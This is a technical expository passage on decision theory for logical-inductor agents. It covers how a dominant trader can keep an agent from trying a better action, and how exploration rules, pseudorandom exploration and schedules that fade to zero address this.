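The prices violate the logical induction criterion only if some efficiently computable trader can exploit them. The obvious candidate buys contracts on the ten. It values the ten correctly, but the contracts never pay out because the agent never takes the ten.

No other trader can exploit the prices either. The algorithm keeps the total gain of all traders below 1 dollar. The dominant trader can lose at most 100 dollars and the rest at most 2, so any one trader's share of the portfolio can gain at most 103 dollars. If the portfolio includes a trader's trades at a quarter of their full size, the full-size trades can gain at most 412 dollars. The limit is higher for traders further down the list, but it is always finite. Adding a rich trader with a fixed budget therefore changes only the size of these limits.

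Garrabrant's result is about what a logical inductor may do, and a particular inductor might behave better. Sam Eisenstat, replying to comments on the post, says that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like a worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but calls this a difficult question.

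The failure also occurs outside the banknote example. In Garrabrant's talk *What would I do* (2020), an agent wins for certain if it goes left and half the time if it goes right. A logical inductor can keep the probability of winning at about one half for going right and about zero for going left. The agent then always goes right, so it gets no feedback on going left.

### Why a positive probability is not enough

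A commenter, William_S, suggested changing the inductor so that every action starts with a probability of at least ε. New traders would enter before each decision with enough money to hold the probabilities at that level. This was meant to make the dominant trader lose its wealth without requiring the agent to take actions it rates as worse.

Eisenstat answered that the dominant trader would lose nothing, because its contracts depend on what the agent does, not on how likely the market thinks it is. Suppose the new traders keep the price of "the agent takes the ten" at 0.10 for 1,000 rounds. If the conditional expected utilities are still 0.5 for the five and 0.2 for the ten, the agent takes the five every round. The new traders lose 10 cents on every share they bought, while the dominant trader's contracts are void each time. The dominant trader can lose money on its mistake only if the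 agent takes the ten on some rounds.

Demski and Garrabrant give another reason why uncertainty alone doesn't help. Suppose an agent is confident that it will go left, but knows that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it go right. Going right has a positive probability, so the conditional expectation is well defined. But it is the expectation for a damaged agent, which may well do many other harmful things. An agent that goes left for that reason has learned nothing about what would happen if it went right with working circuits.

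The problem extends beyond conditional contracts. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a design in which traders make separate predictions for each possible action, and the agent scores them only on the action it took. Benson-Tilsen expects the agent to have false beliefs about the other actions.

### Making the agent take both notes

Garrabrant's fix is to add two exploration rules, which come before the comparison of expected utilities. The agent goes through the following list and follows the first line that applies:

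1. Take the five if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε.
2. Take the ten if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε.
3. Take the five if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10).
4. Take the ten.

The chicken rule is the analogous fix for agents that choose by searching for proofs. Here the agent uses prices and takes any action to which the inductor assigns too low a probability, so it needs no random number generator.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the ten still looks worse. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" falls below 0.01, the agent takes the ten, and anyone who bought a share for less than a cent receives a dollar. If the price stayed well above 0.01, the agent would take the five every time, and anyone who sold shares would profit. So the price settles close to 0.01, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. The agent takes the ten on about 1% of rounds, and traders must be unable to predict which rounds.

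Contracts on the ten are settled on those rounds. Suppose the dominant trader has 100 dollars and holds the ten's expected utility at 0.2. The traders who bet on the ten have 1 dollar between them and stake half their money every round. They get their stake back when the agent takes the five, and they gain 0.8 dollars on each 0.2-dollar contract, four times their stake, when it takes the ten. The table tracks the traders' money through the first four exploration rounds.

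| Exploration round | Contracts sold | Dominant trader's loss | Dominant trader's money afterwards | Other side's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 98 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 92 | 9 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 18 | 74 | 27 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 54 | 20 | 81 |

On the following round, the other side stakes 40.50 dollars. The dominant trader has only 20 dollars left, which is enough to match that stake only at a price of about 0.67. The expected utility of the ten is now above 0.5, so the ten looks better and the agent takes it. With ε at 0.01, reaching this point takes about 400 rounds. More money would not protect the dominant trader for long, because the other side's money triples with each exploration round. Even if the dominant trader started with a million dollars, it would have nothing left after the thirteenth exploration round.

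Different stakes would change these figures, but the dominant trader can't avoid the losses while it keeps making the ten look bad. *Density Zero Exploration* gives the general reason, which is that an agent with a fixed ε takes every action infinitely often whatever the traders do. A trader who keeps making a good action look bad therefore eventually runs out of money.

Once the ten looks better, the first rule makes the agent explore by taking the five when the inductor assigns that action too low a probability. Garrabrant shows that the lower density of rounds on which the agent takes the five is at most ε. That is, for any threshold above ε, the share of fives so far falls below the threshold infinitely often. The share need not converge, because a logical inductor can allow long runs of one action as long as the overall share keeps returning close to the right value.

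With ε at 0.01, taking the five in 1% of rounds lowers average utility from 1 to 0.995. This loss continues forever, as it does for an epsilon-greedy learner with a fixed ε, and shrinking ε is harder here because a rich trader can choose the rounds on which it bets. Garrabrant also warns that exploring could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions, some of which may include a very harmful option. In the 2020 talk, Garrabrant called exploration "the best thing we have right now" for dealing with false beliefs about untaken actions, but agreed that needing it was awful.

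### When a proof would settle the matter

The agent in this example hardly seems to need experience, since anyone who reads the two programs can prove that taking the ten gives a utility of 1. The commenter cousin_it objected that agents with unlimited access to facts about provability need no forced exploration, so the problem may lie in approximating such agents with limited computing power.

Eisenstat agreed that provability can solve the example and described how to build it into a logical inductor. The inductor must give every proved sentence a price of 1, and its prices must obey the rules of propositional logic. Suppose it has proved "if the agent takes the ten, then U = 1". The sentence "the agent takes the ten and U > 1/2" must then have the same price as "the agent takes the ten", so the conditional price is 1 and the dominant trader can no longer push it down.

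*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that a proof can defeat the dominant trader even without these changes. The original algorithm scales down a trader's orders only if the trader might lose more than its budget. Once there is a proof of what the ten pays, a trader can't lose money by buying contracts on the ten in any remaining possible world. Even a trader with a very small budget can then place enormous orders that the dominant trader can't match. Garrabrant's argument therefore fails for the example as stated if the proof arrives before the agent chooses. The post conjectures that the order in which proofs arrive could steer any given logical inductor towards either note.

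The same post proposes a different budget rule, which also limits the number of shares a trader can move at once. Under this rule, a dominant trader keeps its influence after the proof arrives. The resulting prices do not strictly meet the logical induction criterion, because some traders can exploit them by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. But the post reports that all the theorems in the original paper still hold.

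Relying on proofs can also cause the mistake it should prevent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. Suppose the agent found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". It would then take the five, which would make the second half true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

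Eisenstat's main reply to the objection was that logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to. The banknotes only illustrate the difficulty. If the payoff for the ten instead depended on a computation that takes far longer than the agent has to choose, the agent would have to generalise from earlier rounds. If it had never taken the ten, it would have no results from taking it to generalise from.

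## Why exploration rounds must be unpredictable to the agent's own beliefs

If an agent explores on a fixed timetable, the results may never affect its other decisions. Suppose the agent with the two banknotes takes the ten on every hundredth round and compares conditional expected utilities on all the others. The dominant trader can follow the same timetable, making no bets about the ten on exploration rounds and holding the ten's expected utility at 0.2 on the others. The agent takes the five on those other rounds, so the trader's contracts about the ten are void and the trader never loses money. The agent gets a utility of 1 on every hundredth round forever, but still averages only 0.505 per round.

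A logical inductor's prices come to reflect such a timetable. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an efficient program writes out a sequence of provable sentences, one per day, the price of the nth sentence on day n goes to 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. Here the program can write "the agent takes the ten on round n" for the scheduled rounds and "the agent takes the five on round n" for the others. The price of the sentence that the agent takes the ten therefore goes to 1 on the scheduled rounds and to 0 on the others. The agent compares the two notes only on the unscheduled rounds, where its estimate for the ten is the ratio of two prices near 0.

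### Small errors divided by small probabilities

The ten is always worth 1, so "the agent takes the ten and U > 1/2" should have the same price as "the agent takes the ten", which makes the conditional price 1. The table shows what happens if the first price is 0.001 too low.

| Price of "takes the ten" | Price of "takes the ten and U > 1/2", too low by 0.001 | Conditional price | Error in the conditional price |
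|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by 0.01 turns the error of 0.001 into 0.1, and dividing by 0.001 turns it into 1. If the prices for the other utility thresholds have the same error, the third column also gives the conditional expected utility of taking the ten. Once the price of taking the ten is under 0.002, this utility falls below 0.5, the value for the five, and the agent wrongly takes the five.

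A logical inductor's prices become accurate only in the limit, so some error is unavoidable. If the price of taking the ten stays above 0.01, the errors in the ratio can be a hundred times as large as the errors in the prices, but they still go to zero. If that price shrinks as fast as the errors in the prices do, the ratio may never improve.

Errors can also make the ratio too high. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, so it prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01. The probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200%. The cap on conditional prices reduces this to 100%, but an agent that relied on the capped price would still be certain of φ given ψ for no good reason.

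*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) proves a theorem about this kind of division for another model of belief under limited computing power. Its opening example is a bet on whether 7614829 is prime. The number is 271 × 28,099, but someone with no time to factor it can reason that about 6% of numbers of that size are prime and that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 22%. An estimator is an efficient program that produces such estimates for a whole family of questions. It is optimal if no other efficient program has an average squared error that is lower by more than an amount that vanishes in the limit.

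Theorem 3.3 starts with an optimal estimator for whether a condition L holds, and another for a quantity that equals f when L holds and 0 when it does not. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an optimal estimator for f when L holds. The allowed error is larger by a factor of one over the probability of L, so a probability of 0.01 multiplies it by 100. Kosoy's overview therefore adds the condition that this probability is "not too small".

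A related result concerns calibration, the agreement between an estimator's answers and the true averages. If the answers in a share α of cases fall in a given range, the true average over those cases is within √(e/α) of that range, where e vanishes in the limit. With e = 0.0001, the margin is 0.01 if all the answers fall in the range and 0.1 if only 1% do.

The post *Musings on Exploration* applies Theorem 3.3 to agents that explore. It concludes that estimates are generally worse for unlikely actions than for likely ones, so they deteriorate well before an action's probability reaches zero. The theorem shows that a guarantee about the two prices becomes weaker when we divide one by the other. It does not prove that a logical inductor's conditional prices will be this bad, because Kosoy's estimators are not logical inductors and the factor is only an upper limit on the error.

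*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses the extreme case, in which an agent evaluates a policy by assuming that its own program outputs that policy. If the program outputs something else, the assumption contradicts a mathematical fact and has probability zero. To reason about what would follow, the agent would have to decide which laws of logic to give up, and it is unclear whether there is a meaningful way to choose.

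### Pseudorandom relative to the inductor

To keep conditional prices accurate, an agent needs exploration rounds that no trader can pick out in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues formalize this idea with three definitions.

A *divergent weighting* assigns each round a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights sum to infinity. A weight of 1 counts the round fully, a weight of 0 leaves it out, and a weight in between counts it partially. Because no weight exceeds 1, infinitely many rounds must have positive weight.

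A weighting is *generable from the prices* if an efficient program can write, for each n, a formula that computes the nth weight from the prices through day n. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a restricted form of division, all of which are continuous. One such weighting selects every hundredth round. Another depends on the price of some sentence. It is 0 for prices up to 0.50, rises linearly to 1 at 0.51, and stays at 1 for higher prices.

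Now take a sequence of sentences, each of which is provable or disprovable, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the i-th sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p*, relative to the inductor, if for every divergent weighting generable from the prices

(w₁ · T₁ + … + wₙ · Tₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) converges to p

The fraction is the share of true sentences among those the weighting selects. For the sentences "the agent explores on round n", the fixed timetable gives a share of 0.01 if all rounds have the same weight. But a weighting that selects only the multiples of 100 gives 1, and one that selects only the other rounds gives 0, so the sequence is not pseudorandom. If it were pseudorandom with frequency 0.01, all three weightings would give 0.01. About 1% of any infinite set of rounds the dominant trader could pick out from the prices would then be exploration rounds,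 and it would lose money on them.

By the theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies, if an efficiently computable sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. If the agent explores by taking the ten on a pseudorandom 1% of rounds, the price of exploring converges to 0.01. Exploring implies taking the ten, so the price of taking the ten can't be lower than 0.01 in the limit. Because of this lower bound, errors in the conditional price of the ten go to zero along with the errors in the prices.

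### How a trader would profit from a wrong price

The proof constructs a trader that could exploit any other prices. Suppose the sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 0.10, but the price falls below 6 cents infinitely often. The trader buys nothing at 8 cents or more, its full allowance at 6 cents or less, and a proportionate amount in between. The allowance is one share minus any shares it already holds in unsettled sentences.

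The number of shares the trader buys each day is a weighting, because it lies between 0 and 1 and an efficient program computes it from the prices. The weighting is divergent, because the price keeps falling below 6 cents and every sentence is eventually settled, which restores the trader's allowance. By the definition of pseudorandomness, the fraction of the shares it buys that pay a dollar must therefore converge to 10%.

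From some day on, this fraction is at least 9%. The trader never pays more than 8 cents per share, so it gains at least 1 cent per share on average, minus at most 1 dollar for shares still unsettled. By the time it has bought 10,000 shares, it is at least 99 dollars ahead. Its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the inductor's price can fall below 6 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for any price below 10 cents, and a trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high.

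Checking whether a sentence is settled can take longer than an efficient trader has. The trader in the proof therefore runs the check for only a limited number of steps each day and treats the sentence as unsettled until the check succeeds. This delays some purchases but does not prevent them.

A second theorem covers frequencies that vary from day to day and may depend on the prices. Suppose the agent's exploration frequency on day n is pₙ, and no suitable weighting shows a lasting difference between these frequencies and whether the agent explores. Then the difference between the price and pₙ goes to zero. A weighting is suitable if it spreads its weight out enough for earlier results to arrive.

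With the weightings restricted in this way, the result also covers sequences that the first theorem excludes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a block are true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Each block is larger than all earlier blocks together, so the overall share of true sentences keeps swinging. An agent that decided once per block whether to explore would produce such a sequence. If the digits are unpredictable, the price still converges to 0.5.

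Even the second theorem is too weak for exploration that fades to zero, because it makes the difference between price and frequency vanish but does not control their ratio. If the agent explores with frequency 1/n, a price of 1/n² satisfies the theorem's conclusion. On round 1,000, that price would be 0.000001 instead of 0.001, and dividing by it would magnify errors a thousand times more.

### Coins, digits and self-reference

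The simplest way to make exploration rounds unpredictable is to decide each one by tossing a real coin. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the resulting sequence is, with probability one, pseudorandom with frequency p. Each weighting must set its weight for a round before the toss, so it cannot favour the rounds that land heads. However, coins don't fit the standard framework, which requires a program that can list all the axioms, because no program can list the results of random tosses in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor could be built to receive a random bit each day, but they do not develop the idea. An agent that uses coins is also no longer a program whose code determines its action.

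A second source is a computation too slow for traders to run. Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the very fast-growing Ackermann function. Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. Each sentence is either provable or disprovable, but a trader cannot practically find out which. If there is no shortcut for predicting these digits, the price of each sentence goes to 0.1 while its answer is still unknown. An agent that explores when two consecutive digits are both 7 would similarly explore in about 1% of rounds.

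An agent can't use these particular digits because it can't compute them either, and it has to know whether to explore before it acts. It needs a computation that is too slow for traders but fast enough for the agent. This is possible in principle because traders have only polynomial time, whereas the agent already has to wait for the inductor's prices, which can take far longer to compute. For example, the agent might use a digit that takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute on round n. The method still relies on the assumption that no weighting based on the prices can predict the digits.

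The third source is the exploration rule from Garrabrant's fix. In the words of *Musings on Exploration*, the agent takes an action if it is "sufficiently certain that it won't". If the threshold is 0.01 and the ten looks worse, the sentence "the agent takes the ten on round n" is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues call such sentences paradoxical. They proved that for any fraction p between 0 and 1, the price of a sentence that is true exactly when its price is below p converges to p.

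As in the banknote example, traders hold the price near the threshold by buying below it and selling above it. Trades must vary continuously with prices, which prevents a paradox. For example, a trader might buy one share at 0.009, sell one at 0.011, and change its order gradually in between, so that it does nothing at 0.01.

With many traders and many sentences, the inductor's algorithm has to balance all prices at once. Such a balance exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous way of moving the points of a cube within that cube leaves at least one point where it was. In the proof, a full set of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Each price moves up by the number of shares traders would buy, or down by the number they would sell, and stops at 0 and 1. At a point that does not move, traders buy only shares that already cost a dollar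 and sell only shares that cost nothing, so they can't gain. The algorithm then searches for fractional prices close enough to this point that the traders' combined gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars.

The agent takes one note if the price it finds is just below 0.01 and the other if it is just above, and traders can't reliably predict which it will be. If the agent took the ten on 2% of rounds while the price was about 1 cent, a trader could gain about 1 cent per round by buying one share every time. If the agent took the ten on only 0.5% of rounds, a trader could gain half a cent per round by selling one share every time.

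Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that the person will give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if they become confident that it is false, it becomes true. Their probability ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

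The self-referential rule needs neither a coin nor an assumption about slow computations, because the inductor's own prices make the rounds hard to predict. But the general guarantee for these rounds is weaker than pseudorandomness. For every divergent weighting generable from the prices, the average difference between price and truth comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it need not stay close. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* points out that an agent that searches for proofs and follows the chicken rule, unlike one that uses prices, need never carry out the exploratory action.

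### Why reinforcement learners can use a timetable

The GLIE conditions let a designer announce the exploration probabilities in advance, as with ε = 1/n. A timetable with no randomness at all can also provide infinite exploration. Suppose the agent with the two buttons presses the lower-rated button on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the higher-rated one on all others. It explores 1,000 times in a million rounds and never stops, so Q-learning's estimates converge. (The policy is not strictly greedy in the limit, because it explores with certainty on every scheduled round, but the share of rounds on which it is greedy goes to one.)

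The timetable does no harm here because the estimate for button A is an average of rewards the agent has observed. After 1,000 presses, this average is typically off by about 0.013, whether the presses came in a row or over a million rounds. The agent never divides by the probability of pressing A, so a low probability slows learning but does not magnify errors. In a Markov decision process, rewards depend only on the current state and action, so button A gives a reward just as often when everyone expects the agent to press it.

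A timetable can still mislead the agent if the rewards follow the same pattern. Suppose the agent explores on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and button A never pays on those rounds but pays 80% of the time on all others. An agent with a low estimate for A presses A only on the rounds when it never pays, so the estimate stays low and the agent loses 0.3 on almost every round. This does not contradict the convergence theorems. The rewards depend on the round number, so the problem is a Markov decision process only if the state includes whether the current round is a perfect square. Infinite exploration then requires the agent to keep trying A in both kinds of round, but the timetable makes it explore only on perfect squares.

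An agent that explored at random would eventually press A on both kinds of round. *Musings on Exploration* compares exploration to randomised controlled trials, in which random assignment helps separate the effect of a treatment from other influences. It argues that an environment designed to punish exploration is unfair because it targets this ability.

Exploration also serves a different purpose in the two settings. In a comment on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a reader argues that exploring makes sense in a bandit because early rounds provide information for later ones, but calls it a hack to explore in a one-off decision just to make conditional probabilities well defined. The post's author agrees that exploration is a hack but is content to rely on it for now.

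Even a one-off decision can have precedents. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent with a logical inductor learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents, whose choices it can compute. An agent facing the two banknotes once could simulate many simpler agents facing the same choice, some of which would explore. Their exploration would also have to be unpredictable.

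### Choosing a policy at an earlier stage

Unpredictable exploration shows the agent only what happens when it takes an action that its own beliefs did not predict. *Predictable Exploration* points out that taking the same action predictably may have different results. This matters in games and in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards the agent according to the choice the predictor expects. Demski and Garrabrant also conclude that an agent that does not explore is not guaranteed to have realistic beliefs about the actions it doesn't take, but that exploring still gives the wrong answer in some cases.

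In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player cooperates only when it expects the agent to cooperate. If the agent cooperates on an unforeseen exploration round, the other player defects because it expects the agent to defect. The agent learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome, although it might have led to a good one if the other player had expected it. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* describes exploration as cutting every link between the agent's action and whatever predicts it, including links that would have helped the agent.

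Making exploration predictable would bring back the tiny probabilities. Also, a player who could see that the agent would cooperate could exploit it by defecting. The agent would then probably learn to defect too.

The post proposes avoiding the second difficulty by exploring among policies instead of single actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy can be a rule that sets the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. NicerBot, for example, cooperates with a probability slightly above that estimate, perhaps 0.45 when the estimate is 0.40. A player who can see that the agent is using this policy has a reason to cooperate, since cooperating more makes the agent cooperate more. The agent would then learn that the policy works well and start using it on ordinary rounds too.

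To keep its conditional estimates accurate, the agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage of the inductor. For example, it might run the market for only 100 days and use those prices to compare policies. Its exploration is unpredictable at that stage, so every policy keeps a reasonable probability. The agent would then run the market to day 10,000, use the later prices to estimate what the other player will do, and apply the chosen policy to that estimate to select an action. Another player who reasons with the resources of day 10,000 can work out the agent's choice and respond to it.

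According to the post, some agents based on logical inductors would still defect against NicerBot. A more far-sighted player might also cooperate selectively to teach the agent an even more generous policy.

It is also unclear how early the agent should choose its policy. An agent that chooses early has had little time to learn and may choose poorly, but one that waits may choose too late for others to predict its choice. The post suggests choosing at the earliest stage where the agent can do so sensibly, but does not define "sensibly". An early market also cannot evaluate every possible way of responding to later prices, because there are far too many. The policies would have to depend on a small number of important beliefs, and the post gives no method for choosing those beliefs.

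*An environment for studying counterfactuals* also points out that later stages of the inductor can work out that the agent did not explore. Those stages again give the untaken actions probabilities close to zero, so the agent can't use its later knowledge to improve its estimates for them.

The post formalizes this as a small problem in which an agent receives a probability distribution that accurately describes its own behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. The agent must then predict the outcome of each action. The criteria for judging the agent are its utility and the accuracy of its prediction for the action it takes.

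Suppose the agent takes the ten only when it explores, which happens 1% of the time. If it ignores the observation, it can condition on taking the ten, which has probability 0.01, but it loses anything else it could have learned from the observation about the two notes. If it uses the observation and learns that it will not explore, the probability of taking the ten drops to zero and the conditional expectation is undefined. The post describes the agent that ignores the observation as doing "okay but not great" and leaves designing a better one to future work.

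## How rarely a logical-inductor agent can explore

An agent that explores at a fixed rate never stops losing utility to exploration. In *What would I do*, Garrabrant mentions that an agent can do better with density-zero exploration, which happens infinitely often but on a fraction of rounds that tends to zero.

Such a schedule must make the agent explore enough that a trader who keeps the agent from trying a good action loses money without limit, but so little that the value the agent loses per round goes to zero. To see which schedules do both, suppose that on round n the agent with the two banknotes tosses a coin that traders can't predict. It takes the note that looks worse with probability εₙ, and the other note otherwise.

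### Schedules against a trader that bets on every round

| Exploration probability on round n | Expected explorations in a million rounds | Does the trader lose without limit? | Does the lost value per round vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 1/n | 14.4 | Yes | Yes |

If the agent explores in round n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma it eventually stops exploring. It has a 29% chance of never exploring at all, and after round 10 the chance that it ever explores again is below 1 in 1,000. The dominant trader, which has most of the money and makes taking the ten look bad, can wait until after round 10 and then bet with almost no risk.

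At a fixed exploration rate of 0.01, the dominant trader runs out of money, but the agent loses an average of 0.005 per round forever. If the agent instead explores with probability 1/n on round n, the probabilities still have an infinite sum, so a trader that risks at least some fixed amount on every round loses without limit. Once its estimates are accurate, the agent loses 0.5 each time it explores. Over a million rounds it explores an expected 14.4 times, so it loses about 7.2 in total, or only 0.000007 per round.

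This calculation assumes that an exploration affects only the round in which it happens. *Musings on Exploration* lists actions for which that is false, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If such a disastrous action is always available, an agent that tries every action infinitely often will eventually take it, regardless of how fast exploration fades. The usual setting for logical-inductor agents can't represent this danger, because it gives each round a separate utility.

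### A trader that bets only on powers of two

A trader doesn't have to bet on every round. Suppose the dominant trader makes the ten look bad only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, while the agent explores with probability 1/n. The agent then explores on the k-th of these rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is the first schedule in the table, so the trader's expected losses are finite. If the trader starts on round 2,048, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever losing money.

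The agent then takes the five on almost every power of two. If all rounds matter equally, it loses little, because only 19 of the first million rounds are in this set. But the agent may face different decisions on different rounds, and the most important ones could fall in this set.

Reducing exploration more slowly doesn't help if traders can compute the schedule efficiently. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/ln n from round 3 on. A trader can bet on the first round where this probability is below 1/2, then the first where it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Its first four bets would be on rounds 8, 55, 2,981 and 8,886,111. Over all the rounds the trader bets on, the agent would explore less than once on average.

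The failure is worse for an agent that explores by price, taking an action when the action's price falls below 1/n. A reply to a question under *What would I do* describes three traders that act only on a very sparse set of rounds, in the game where going left always wins and going right wins half the time:

- The richest trader holds the expected utility of going left at 0.
- Another keeps the price of "the agent goes left" just above the exploration threshold.
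- A third keeps the expected utility of going right slightly above 0.

The agent never goes left on these rounds, so the richest trader never loses anything. Keeping the price above the threshold is also cheap, since buying one share per round on rounds that are powers of two costs only about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total.

In reinforcement learning, a separate visit count for each state keeps exploration of that state from declining while the agent is elsewhere. A logical-inductor agent needs something similar for every set of rounds that a trader can pick out.

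### A separate count for every computable set

The fix is to make the agent explore infinitely often on every efficiently computable infinite set of rounds. A set X is efficiently computable if some program can decide whether n is in X in time polynomial in n. Other fixed sets don't matter, because a trader can't compute them fast enough to use them to choose when to trade.

There are infinitely many efficiently computable sets, but each has a program, so the agent can put them in a list. It can attach a time limit to each program, so that it never has to determine whether a program is efficient. It then gives each set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. For example, the first set might get 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The probability of exploring on round n is

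εₙ = sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n, where n is the k-th member of X

Consider a version with only three sets: all rounds, with weight 0.5, the even rounds, with weight 0.25, and the powers of two from 2 on, with weight 0.25. Round 16 is the 16th of all rounds, the 8th even round and the 4th power of two, so

ε₁₆ = 0.5/16 + 0.25/8 + 0.25/4 = 0.125

Round 17 belongs only to the first set, so the agent explores on it with probability 0.5/17, or about 0.03. The difference grows with time. On round 1,024 the agent explores with probability 0.026, about 53 times its probability on round 1,023.

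To prove that exploration never ends on any infinite set X in the list, consider only the term for X. On the k-th member of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. These probabilities add up to at least

p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)

which is infinite because p(X) is positive. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the agent explores infinitely often on X with probability one. This holds for all the sets at once, because a list of events that each have probability zero still has probability zero in total.

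The proof that εₙ goes to zero splits the list in two. To get εₙ below 0.01, we choose finitely many sets whose weights add up to more than 0.995. The remaining weights add up to less than 0.005, and 1/k is never more than 1, so the remaining sets contribute less than 0.005 on any round. Each chosen set either ends or has members at ever higher positions. From some round on, every chosen set that contains n has 1/k below 0.005, so the chosen sets also contribute less than 0.005 in total. The same argument works for any other positive target.

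The agent can't add up infinitely many terms, but on round n it can use just the first n sets in the list. This removes only finitely many terms from each set's sum, so both proofs still hold.

The trader that searched for rounds with a low exploration probability fails against the mixture only because traders can't compute εₙ efficiently. If they could, the set of rounds that this trader chose would be efficiently computable. The list would then include that set, so the agent would explore on its k-th member with probability at least p(X)/k. For large k, this is more than 1/2ᵏ, which contradicts how the trader chose the rounds. The agent can compute εₙ because it has more time than the traders.

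The proof does not cover traders that choose rounds by looking at prices. A trader that cannot compute εₙ could still read the price of "the agent explores on round n" and bet only when that price is very low. To cover these traders, the list would have to include rules that depend on prices, and a proof would have to account for how the agent's exploration affects those prices.

### How long one set may have to wait

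The mixture explores no more in total than the 1/n schedule. In the first N rounds, a set has at most N members, so its term adds at most p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) expected explorations. Since the weights add to 1, the total over all sets is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 14.4 for a million rounds. *Musings on Exploration* likens this roughly logarithmic growth to the rate at which a reinforcement-learning method returns to rarely taken actions.

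All the sets share these few explorations, so a set with a small weight can go an extremely long time without one. The table shows how many members of X must pass before X's own term provides one expected exploration.

| Weight p(X) | Members of X until one expected exploration |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 12,367 |
| 0.05 | 272 million |
| 0.01 | about 1.5 × 10⁴³ |

For a weight of 0.01, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has to reach 100, which takes about 10⁴³ terms. Halving the weight roughly squares the number of members needed. At most 100 sets can have a weight of 0.01 or more, so the wait is even longer for all the others, unless they overlap with sets with larger weights. If X consists of the powers of two, its 10⁴³rd member has about 3 × 10⁴² digits.

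Both proofs also work if the probability falls as p(X)/√k instead of p(X)/k, because 1/√k also goes to zero and has an infinite sum. A set with weight 0.01 would then reach one expected exploration after about 2,600 members, but the agent might explore up to about 2,000 times in a million rounds. If each exploration loses 0.5, the average loss would be up to 0.001 per round. This is a fifth of the loss from exploring at a fixed rate of 0.01, and it continues to fall with more rounds.

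### When the results arrive late

When an unpredictable coin decides whether the agent explores, the Borel-Cantelli lemma is enough to prove that it explores infinitely often. Suppose instead that the agent explores on round n exactly if the price of "the agent explores on round n" is below εₙ. The mixture still sets εₙ, but εₙ is now a threshold for the price. Infinite exploration then needs a different proof, because traders influence when the agent explores.

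The obvious proof is by contradiction. If the agent explored only finitely often on some set X, then after the last exploration the price on the k-th member of X would be at least p(X)/k, because a lower price would have made the agent explore. A trader could then sell one share on every member of X, collecting p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, and paying out only finitely many dollars. This would exploit the market, but a logical inductor cannot be exploited, so the agent must explore infinitely often on X.

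This proof has a gap if the deductive process takes a long time to settle whether the agent explored. Until then, each share the trader has sold might still cost it a dollar, but to exploit the market, a trader must keep its possible losses bounded on every day.

Suppose the result for the k-th member of X arrives only when the agent reaches the 2k-th member. The table compares two traders at the 1,024th member. For simplicity, we assume a price of 1/k and no explorations so far.

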